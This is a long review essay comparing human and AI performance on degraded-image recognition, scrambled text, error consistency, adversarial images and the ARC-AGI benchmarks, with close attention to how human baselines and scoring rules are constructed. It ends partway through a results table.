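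People who chose from ten names for the object in each fogged picture were right 69.9% of the time. With the same pictures and options, GPT-6 Luna scored 51.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3%, so whether people do better depends on which current model they are compared with. Of the objects that each model could name from a plain black shape, GPT-6 Luna still recognised 59% in the fogged version and Gemini 84%. People judged only the fogged pictures, so we can't say how much the fog reduced their accuracy.

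Vadaei and colleagues also traced where more conventional vision models went wrong by adding the parts of the picture one at a time. One model, DINOv2, recognised 54% of the shapes after the researchers placed them in the mirror, 15% after they added fog, and 6.5% when the unrelated scene showed through. Most of the loss came before the researchers added the misleading scene. Adding the fog also changed the contrast and colours, so they can't say which of these caused the drop.

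*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger human lead. Its 12 tasks include reading words with missing strokes, finding figures among coloured dots, recognising animals from sparse black and white patches, and spotting a word or animal hidden in the layout of a scene. Seven people averaged 66.4% on a sample of the items, while the best of 11 models averaged 29.7% on the full set. The models did much better on ordinary photographs of animals, averaging 78.4%.

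Pu and colleagues removed pictures whose subject people couldn't recognise. This ensures that the items are solvable, but it also leaves out items that only a machine might solve. Funke and colleagues showed with cropped photographs how much it can matter whether people or machines select the material. Some of the tasks also require specific knowledge, such as Chinese idioms or the identity of the person in an abstract portrait.

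The form of the question may matter even more. Vadaei and colleagues gave viewers ten names to choose from, one of which was right. Pu and colleagues had models answer in their own words, and gave no credit for a correct description of the visible scene if it left out the hidden word. A model that describes two cats on a sofa may be unable to see the word their outlines form, or it may have thought it was being asked about the scene. Having to work out what the question asks is the kind of extra demand that Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to rule out. I suspect it accounts for only part of the gap, because it applies less to the words with missing strokes, which have no second scene to describe.

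Current models can still fail when ordinary damage to the input is severe enough. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports that heavy blur or covering reduced most of the 25 open models it tested to guessing on multiple-choice questions. But people can't read a completely blurred chart either, so without human scores this isn't evidence that people do better.

### Scrambled words and ambiguous puzzles

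Damaged text was once a popular example of human flexibility. Most readers can make sense of "the jduge raed the lteter", especially when the first and last letters of each word stay in place. *Word Form Matters* (2025) attributes this to the overall form of each word and to context. For example, a reader who has just read "the nurse gave the patient a" already half expects "medicine".

Language models mostly cope well with scrambled words, even though scrambling breaks up the familiar chunks in which they receive text. *Word Form Matters* cites research from 2023 in which GPT-4 accurately reconstructed words even when the scrambling was extreme. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) looked for the reason by studying BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Sperduti's explanation is that few English words become identical if you ignore the order of their inner letters,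 as "form" and "from" do, and that those few usually appear in very different contexts. Versions of BERT that Sperduti trained on scrambled Wikipedia text lost less accuracy than expected.

The evidence in the two papers doesn't settle whether people or machines read scrambled text better, but it does show that machines can read it too. It also suggests that the task was never very hard, since English has enough redundancy for a fairly simple method to work.

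A solver can fail a visual puzzle by misreading the picture, misjudging the rule, or both. *Unicode Analogies* (Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, 2023) makes the pictures hard to interpret without adding any noise. Its puzzles resemble Raven's matrices, a common intelligence test in which the solver completes a pattern, but they use characters from the world's writing systems. One row might show three characters that share only one feature, which is that each contains two dots. The next row has two characters and a gap, and the solver picks one of four characters to fill it. Each character is clear but has many features, and the solver can tell which one matters only by comparing it with the other characters.

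On puzzles made from characters, thirty graduates got 55.5% right and the best of the specialised networks got 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%. On a harder set, the scores were 71.9% and 31.7%. Spratley and colleagues built that set from the half of the problem types on which people's lead was largest, which partly explains the wider gap. Their more telling result came from puzzles with one type of rule, on which one network scored 52.2% when the test reused characters from its training and 34.5% when all the characters were new. Much of what it had learned was evidently about particular characters rather than features such as dots or closed loops.

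These networks were small and built for a single type of puzzle, so their failure is weak evidence about current models. GPT-6 Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't show whether current models can handle distorted input either, because every cell in those games is clearly visible. A person or model that can find a rule in a clean grid may fail to find it when a tenth of the cells are wrong.

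### Where people still lead

People lead models most securely on pictures whose subject is hidden in another scene or has to be assembled from scattered parts, but even there, most of the evidence about current models comes from one study with seven participants. People beat most models, but not the best ones, on broken or fogged outlines. The evidence that people lead on sketches, silhouettes and blurred images dates from 2021, and I would not assume that they still do. The best models were already well ahead of people on unevenly lit and randomly covered images in 2025, and by 2021 they had overtaken people's first-glance performance on noisy images.

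The argument for a human target in vision is therefore much weaker than it was in 2018. The average person's score on covered pictures is now a lower target than what EVA-G has already achieved. Human performance is still a useful minimum for hidden pictures, where most models fall well short of it. Average scores don't show whether people and machines fail on the same pictures.

A better experiment would use the same set of objects for every kind of damage. The researchers would first check which undamaged objects each person and model can name, and count only those. They would then show half of the damaged objects in their original scenes and half on a plain background. If the machines' lead on covered pictures came from the background, it should shrink or vanish when the background is plain.

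One group of people would see each picture for 200 milliseconds, and another for as long as they liked. The instructions would tell both people and models that something might be hidden. Some would answer in their own words, and others would choose from a list. If current models did as well as people with a list but not without one, their trouble with hidden pictures would mostly be in noticing or naming the right thing, not in seeing it. People and models would each screen half of the items, so that neither side's blind spots determined what went into the test.

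The same method would work for puzzles. Researchers could take grid puzzles that a solver has shown it can handle, make new ones with the same types of rule, and randomly change some of the cells, leaving enough intact to identify the rule. The drop in score would measure how well the solver reasons from unreliable information, separately from how well it reasons in general. If people's scores fell by ten points and a model's by forty, people would have an advantage worth copying, even if the model had started out ahead.

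## Do people and machines fail on the same problems?

In most studies that have checked, people's mistakes overlap more with other people's than with machines', and machines often share mistakes with one another. People and machines do fail on some of the same problems, but how many depends on the problems and how researchers chose them.

### Counting shared errors

Suppose two observers each name 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore agree on 68% by chance, where "agree" means that both are right or both are wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a measure of agreement beyond that level:

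error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 84% of the pictures, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. In that case, 12 of each observer's 20 mistakes are on the same pictures, halfway between the 4 shared mistakes that chance would produce and the 20 they would share if they always failed together.

The measure doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry, they count as agreeing.

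Error consistency scores are easiest to interpret when both observers are equally accurate. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two such observers would score 0.5 if one copied half of the other's answers and responded independently to the rest. Unequal accuracy makes a low score ambiguous. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, their score can't exceed about 0.15, even if the weaker observer misses every picture that the stronger one misses.

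Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared the mistakes of people with those of convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. On pictures that gave one object the surface texture of another, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and the standard network ResNet-50. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system and gave it feedback connections. Its mistakes were much more like ResNet-50's, with an error consistency of 0.711, than like people's, with 0.066.

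People were more accurate than the networks in these experiments, which limits how high the human-machine scores could have been. But Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger set of results from the 2021 study of 52 models and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real. Many of the differences between models, however, were too small to distinguish from noise. Even with 400 pictures, the margin of uncertainty around a single score can span 0.2, which is about the size of the human-machine gap.

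### Which models err most like people

Xu and colleagues used data from the same 2021 study to ask which types of model make the most human-like errors. Their scale of human difficulty, which has reference, near, far and extreme bands, helped them choose where to compare errors. In the reference band, people and models make too few errors for a useful comparison. In the extreme band, people are guessing, so even two people's errors hardly overlap. That leaves the near band, where distortion makes people moderately less accurate, and the far band, where they struggle but still do better than chance.

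The 31 models were convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another) and vision-language models (which learn from pictures paired with text). Besides error consistency, Xu and colleagues measured how often two observers who both got a picture wrong gave the same wrong answer. They averaged the two measures and divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

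Vision-language models scored well on human-likeness in both the near and far bands. In the near band, convolutional networks were about as human-like as the vision-language models, and vision transformers were the least human-like. In the far band, the transformers caught up with the vision-language models, and the convolutional networks fell behind. With heavy blur or random noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

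Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Some models came close on particular distortions, mainly in the near band, where people who misread a picture often misread it in the same way. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion can make a picture look like some other particular thing, and that some of these resemblances mislead models too. In the far band, people's errors varied more from person to person.

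The ranking of model types is less certain than the gap between models and people, partly because so few people took part. The vision transformers were also often very accurate on the easier pictures, and by Klein and colleagues' argument this alone could lower their error consistency. Many of the vision-language models had learned from far more pictures than the other models, so it's unclear whether language made their errors more human-like. The 31 models also don't include any current general-purpose models.

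### An exam of easy questions

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Google, wanted questions that people find easy but leading models sometimes get wrong. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

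The researchers began by collecting examples of simple AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They included a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to seem absurd, a requirement the researchers call "shock value".

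Each question that passed became the "seed" of a family. The researchers wrote variants that changed names, layout or other details but required the same skill, and kept a variant only if it also made at least one model fail. This produced 315 families. Four people then attempted each seed without a calculator, a search engine or AI, and the researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three of them answered correctly. They removed another 115 after checking for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. The final exam has 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions in all.

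Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these runs, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, 16 runs in total. This standard is strict because even one wrong answer in six lowers the chance considerably. If a model gets a question right on five of its six runs, there is only a one in three chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct.

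| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 runs of a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The best five models average 85.8% on the 16-run measure. Every model in the table could solve nearly every family at least once in 16 runs, so they seldom lacked the skill altogether. But they were inconsistent, and some small changes to a question were enough to reveal this.

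### Sixteen tries for a person

The right-hand column has no comparable human score because people attempted only the seeds, and each person attempted a given seed once. On the seeds in the final exam, 90.8% of their answers were correct, but this is partly because of how the seeds were selected. Every seed kept for the exam had at least three correct answers out of four, so the average couldn't have been below 75%. On all 315 candidate seeds, it was 80.3%.

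The 90.8% isn't enough to work out how often a person would get all 16 right, because the tries may not be independent. Assuming independence gives people a score of 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%, which is below GPT-6 Luna's. But the same assumption gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, and its actual score was 92.4%.

The calculation fails because Astra's errors are not independent. It tends to miss the same few questions every time and get the rest right every time. Its error rate of 2.2% is equivalent to always missing 12 of the 544 questions. If those 12 were all in different families, the other 124 families (91%) would be perfect, which is close to the real figure. Astra is an extreme case. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always missed, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

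Nobody knows which pattern people would follow. Someone who miscounts through carelessness might be right on the next try, while someone who has misunderstood the question would probably be wrong again. This is awkward to test because a person who sees the same question four times will remember the answer, whereas a model starts afresh on each run. Researchers could instead give people new variants over several days, but this would measure something slightly different.

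### A reversed order of difficulty

People and models struggled with different kinds of questions. On the candidate seeds, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on vision (84%). The models' order was the reverse, from 98% on mathematical tasks down to 83% on vision. Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 narrower categories. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

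The human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds, but the figures for the 18 models cover only the 136 that were selected, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The five models used to select the seeds showed the same order on all 315 as the 18 models did on the 136, so the difference in seeds probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The selection of questions is a bigger problem. A writer may have to make a mathematical question long and fiddly before a leading model gets it wrong, and such questions are also hard for people who have only pen and paper. A model may fail on a visual question as simple as an ordinary picture of overlapping keys. The exam could therefore exaggerate how hard people find mathematical questions relative to visual ones. The −0.64 describes questions chosen to make models fail, so we shouldn't expect the same figure for everyday questions.

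Within the final set, human results were a poor predictor of model results. The models averaged 89% on the 86 seeds that all four people solved and 93% on the 50 that only three people solved. But we can't learn much about harder questions from this comparison, because the researchers had already removed the seeds that people struggled with most.

An AI model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture. Misjudging a position, direction or path was the most common error, followed by miscounting. About one in six failures involved difficulty with a partly hidden or overlapping object. More reasoning rarely helped on visual tasks. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its 16-run score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks but only 3.1 on visual ones.

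Models from different companies often failed on the same variant. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models missed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. The convolutional networks of 2020 also tended to fail on the same problems as each other.

People and AI overlap more in what they find difficult on tests that weren't designed to catch AI out, though the amount of overlap varies. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites research in which language models preserved much of the human order of difficulty on some exams and less on others. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and models judged how likely various outcomes were. The models generally reasoned for longer about cases on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of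 up to 0.50, but people's judgements were closer to each other's than to the models'.

Other results give less support for predicting machine errors from human ones. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reviews studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. Items on which human markers disagreed weren't necessarily hard for the models, and models could struggle with items that people marked consistently. Using larger models doesn't necessarily help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that as models grow, their estimates of question difficulty converge on one another's instead of on students' actual results.

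### Errors that come from predicting text

What each system developed to do may explain these differences. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this idea to language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. They reasoned that a model should do better on tasks that are common online, and on tasks whose correct answer is a likely piece of text. This should hold even where likelihood is irrelevant, such as when the task is to follow a fixed rule.

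Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, provide a clear test. A shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers and is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was shifted by 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who can count back 13 letters would presumably have no more trouble counting back 12.

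GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text, as well as on the task. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. It also converted 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit correctly, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but got the answer wrong when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead.

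GPT-4 is now an old model, and later training reduced these effects but did not at first remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, although this task is much rarer than using the first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also produced more reasoning text before unlikely answers, another sign that these cases were harder for it.

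A similar pattern appears in Humanity's First Exam. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail. McCoy and colleagues' theory would predict these errors, though the exam doesn't establish their cause. The theory helps to explain why models fail where people don't, but familiarity can mislead people too. On a question about an event that never happened, three of the four people who attempted it named a real treaty.

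### Pictures made to mislead

Adversarial images, such as the panda that a network labelled a gibbon, long seemed the clearest evidence that machines fail in ways people don't. To make one, a program works out how each pixel affects a network's answer, then adjusts the pixels in whatever direction makes the wrong label more likely. It limits how far each pixel can change, so the picture looks almost the same to a person.

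Later research has made the contrast less absolute. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone took people's agreement with the networks' labels, such as "crossword puzzle", as a sign that people and machines rely on some similar features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this shows. Its experiments suggest that people made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of options. With better controls, their agreement with the networks fell to near chance.

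Many of those images looked obviously strange. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much fainter changes, of between 2 and 16 steps on the usual 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph. For example, the researchers took a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck and altered it to make networks classify one copy as a cat and the other as a truck. They then asked people which picture looked more like a cat, and let them look for as long as they liked.

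People chose the picture that the networks favoured a few percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the size of the changes. Damage to the photograph can't easily explain this, because the researchers had altered both pictures to the same degree. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns. But the patterns only slightly influenced people who had no better basis for choosing, whereas they could completely change a network's answer.

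Engineers have tried to fix this weakness through adversarial training, in which a network practises on altered pictures. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust to such changes than human vision. It argues that the images a network accepts as examples of a concept can vary in far more independent ways than the images a person would accept, which gives an attacker many more ways to fool the network.

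Robust networks can also disagree with people about what a picture shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained networks confidently disagreed. One network might label a picture a golden retriever and the other a container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

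Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. These low scores are partly a result of the design. The two networks give opposite answers, so a person's choice must match exactly one of them, and the four scores must average 50%. Individual scores could still have differed, so the result does show that none of the networks was much closer to people than the others.

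Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. These networks' choices matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This comparison avoids the 50% problem, but it isn't quite fair, because the pictures exploited weaknesses of networks similar to these 17. Nobody has made a comparable set to exploit the differences between people, which would be difficult because researchers can't calculate how each pixel affects a person's answer.

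### Using the differences

These findings weaken the case for using how hard people find a task to judge how hard it is for a model. Anyone who ranked a model's tasks this way could trust the model with tasks it does badly. Xu and colleagues' scale is still useful for its intended purpose of comparing errors on pictures that people find equally hard, but it doesn't show that those pictures are equally hard for a machine.

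Failing on different problems from people does not by itself make a machine worse, and neither does using a different method. The differences may even make people more useful as a comparison group, because they show where a machine needs checking and who could check it. The table applies error-consistency scores from the 2020 study to an imaginary case in which two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right.

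| Pair | Error consistency | Pictures both get wrong | Pictures only one gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 5 | 30 |
| Two people | 0.331 | 9 | 21 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 | 15 | 9 |

If each observer checks the other's work, the person and the network both miss only 5 pictures, while the two networks both miss 15. But someone then has to settle 30 disagreements, compared with 9 for the two networks, and without an answer key they need some idea of which observer to believe. Studies that compare errors by type can provide this. Humanity's First Exam suggests that the person deserves more trust in a disagreement about how many keys are on a ring, and the model in one about a chain of deductions.

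## What the human score on an abstraction test measures

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 AI approaches to the ARC puzzles, lists human performance as 100% on all three editions but also reports that the average person scores 60% on ARC-AGI-2. Both figures come from tests of people, but the 60% is roughly what one person scores, while the 100% means that at least one person in a group solved each puzzle. Whether AI has caught up with people depends on which figure it has to match.

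### Two testers and 1,729 online workers

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-1 is close to what one person can achieve. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people tried the private evaluation puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. They were probably not typical. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the second edition, attributes scores above 97% to people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution.

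LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested a much larger group of 1,729 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid jobs. Most participants received five puzzles at random from the 800 public ones, which Chollet had divided into a training set and a harder evaluation set. They had three attempts at each puzzle, with no per-puzzle time limit. The pay was $10, with a possible $1 bonus.

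| | Training set | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The figures in the right-hand column range from 48% to 99%, although they all describe the same people working on the same puzzles. The figure in the last row is easy to reach because about ten people tried each puzzle and only one had to solve it. If each of ten people had a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. AI models now get two attempts at each ARC puzzle, so the 60.2% figure is the closest match to how researchers score a model.

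Differences between the puzzles can't easily explain why the two testers did so much better than the online workers. The testers solved the private puzzles, which Chollet and colleagues say have generally proved harder than the public evaluation ones. Dropouts don't explain the gap either, although 242 of the 946 people on the evaluation set gave up partway. LeGris and colleagues recalculated the three-attempt average as if these people had failed all their remaining puzzles, and then as if they had solved them all. The average was 55.9% in the first case and still only 68.9% in the second.

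The online workers' scores also varied widely. On the evaluation set, 33.8% of workers solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. If each worker had a 64% chance of solving each of five random puzzles, about 11% would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of the extra variation comes from people who left after one or two puzzles, but most of it probably reflects differences in ability or effort.

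### How much people vary

Five puzzles are too few to measure one person well. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave people up to 75 puzzles from the ARC training set, a selection they call CogARC. Forty people recruited through a university job board, who earned $30 and were supervised on a video call, solved 89.5% of the puzzles within three attempts. Another 220 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, earned $5 plus 10 to 20 cents for each correct answer. They averaged 80.1%, with individual scores ranging from 13.7% to 100%.

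The real range was probably wider, because the researchers excluded 13 online workers who had solved ten puzzles or fewer. The groups differed in pay, supervision, education and screen layout, any of which could explain the nine-point gap between them. A benchmark's designers can therefore move the human baseline by several points through ordinary choices about whom to recruit and how to treat them.

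As the session went on, people started drawing their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. Tiredness may have hidden some improvement from practice, but the result gives no reason to think that human baselines are low because the participants were new to the format.

People also made many of the same mistakes. In a puzzle that required completing a rotated pattern, 54 people drew the correct grid on their first attempt, but more drew one of three wrong grids. The demonstrations evidently suggested a different rule to many people. An AI model that drew one of those grids would get no credit, even though it had generalised much as people do.

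### At least two solvers

For ARC-AGI-2, 407 members of the public worked individually on computers in a conference room. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, so people automatically score 100% by this standard.

About a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid. Chollet and colleagues counted a person towards the minimum number of solvers for solving just one of a puzzle's grids, while an AI model has to solve them all for full credit. However, they also report that two independent testers completed every puzzle in the three evaluation sets, so the looser rule for people may have mattered little.

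Chance has a larger effect on the score. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle. If ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two succeed and the puzzle is included in the test. Its recorded success rate will then be at least 20%, or twice the true figure. Average scores from the sessions used to select the puzzles are therefore somewhat higher than new volunteers would get on the same puzzles.

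Several of these averages are in circulation:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 62% | Attempts at test grids, including many that the designers later dropped |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids after selection |
| 75% | Attempts grouped by puzzle, after selection |
| 60% | The average human score that Epoch AI, a research group, gives for the test |
| About 50% | Attempts at the puzzles used to rank AI models (an estimate) |
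| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |

Averaging the success rates for each puzzle can give quite a different result from pooling all attempts. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and two solve it. The average of the two success rates is 60%, but only 4 of the 12 attempts, or 33%, succeeded.

The estimate of about 50% is the most relevant for comparisons with AI, because it concerns the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its ranking. Judging by a chart in Chollet and colleagues' paper, about 4.8 people on average solved each puzzle in this set. ARC Prize says that nine or ten people typically tried each puzzle, which gives a success rate of 48% to 53%. This is lower than the estimates of 66% and 75% partly because the designers moved the puzzles that most people found easy into the public training set. The figure is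 rough, since as few as two people tried some puzzles, and the success rate would be higher if the average number of people who tried each puzzle was lower than nine.

All these averages may understate what people can do. Anyone who looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as having attempted it, and someone who wanted more $5 bonuses had good reason to skip the hard ones.

When AI overtook people depends on which human score is used. Vahdati and colleagues list scores of 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is above the 50% estimate; 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is above 66%; and 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is above 75%. In November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%, which is still below 100%. But the 100% figure combines the successes of a group of people, while the 95.8% is one model's score. For a fair comparison, researchers would have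 to measure the share of puzzles that at least two out of ten models could solve.

Errors also appear when other papers cite these figures. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 to "expert" panels, but the testers were members of the public not selected for skill. They also say the average online worker solved 77% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, while LeGris and colleagues found 64%.

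### Ninety minutes of unexplained games

In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the general public at a centre in San Francisco, though the paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives 486. They didn't know that the games had anything to do with AI. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game finished. People had one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. After 20 minutes on a game, the staff asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop. The designers tried out 414 games and kept 135, each of which at least two people had finished.

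ARC Prize's published table of results for the 25 public games adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only to 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished the game code-named bp35. In 15 of the 25, fewer than half of the players finished.

Finishing a game is a demanding measure because someone who completes eight of nine levels counts as having failed. Four people did this on bp35, though they had clearly learned most of the game. Many others stopped early. Half of all unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although players could have continued for 20. With $5 on offer for each game, it made sense to leave a hard one and hope the next was easier.

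Other features of the test made people look better. The designers excluded sessions in which someone had rushed through the games, and they ignored attempts of 30 actions or fewer. The public games are also deliberately easier than the hidden ones that ARC Prize uses to rank AI models. The 42% therefore reasonably describes what paid volunteers did in one session on the easier games, but it's a poor estimate of what people could do if they tried as hard as possible. People would probably finish fewer of the hidden games under the same conditions.

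### How a game becomes a percentage

An AI model's score depends on how many actions it takes as well as how far it gets. For each level that it finishes,

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

ARC Prize's documentation gives some examples. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the baseline can earn at most 115% for a level, so a lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's explanation also gives 115%.)

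Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model finishes the first two levels in 10 actions each and the next two in 20, but never finishes the fifth. Its score is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 15 ≈ 32%

The model has finished four of the five levels, two of them as efficiently as the human baseline. Someone who sees a score of 32%, against 100% for humans, might well imagine a much weaker player.

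The final score is the average of the game scores, each capped at 100%. *ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring as a way to separate nearly human performance from much worse performance. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, but would earn 50% without squaring. The rule therefore makes moderately inefficient players, human or machine, look very inefficient. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

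### The median of those who finished

The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median player's. In at least one level, a player who made an unlucky early choice could no longer finish in the minimum number of actions, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize also raised the limit on level scores from 100% to 115% at the same time, so that a good player could make up for one weak level. ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

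ARC Prize's "median player" is the median of the people who finished the level, not of everyone who tried it. Suppose ten people try a level. Five finish it, in 12, 15, 20, 28 and 45 actions, and five don't finish. The baseline was 15 actions under the old rule and is 20 under the new one, which raises the score of an AI that takes 30 actions from 25% to 44%. The person who took 20 actions came third out of ten. If the median included the five who didn't finish, it would fall between the person who took 45 actions and someone who didn't finish.

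The change makes no difference when only two or three people finish a level. ARC Prize picks the slower of the two middle players when the number of finishers is even, so the median of two or three finishers is still the second-best player. According to the published table, this happens on the last level of five of the 25 public games. On bp35, for example, the baseline for the last level comes from the second-best of 14 players. Last levels also carry the most weight, so the score depends most on the levels where the human comparison is most selective.

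Leaving out people who didn't finish is practical, because there is no count of the actions they needed to finish. ARC Prize could still account for them by publishing both the share of people who finished each level and the number of actions that finishers took. It has released the data needed to calculate both for the public games, but its headline score uses only the second.

### From below 1% to 100%

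When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. The scoring rules alone can't explain this, because a model that finished only the first level of every game at the baseline pace would have scored about 2% to 5% on games with six to ten levels. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored around 48% on the public games, so people were far ahead under these conditions.

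ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of play by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both often noticed what an action did but failed to work out how it helped win the game. They also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

The scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" uses the memory features that the model's maker designed, and preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next.

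| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
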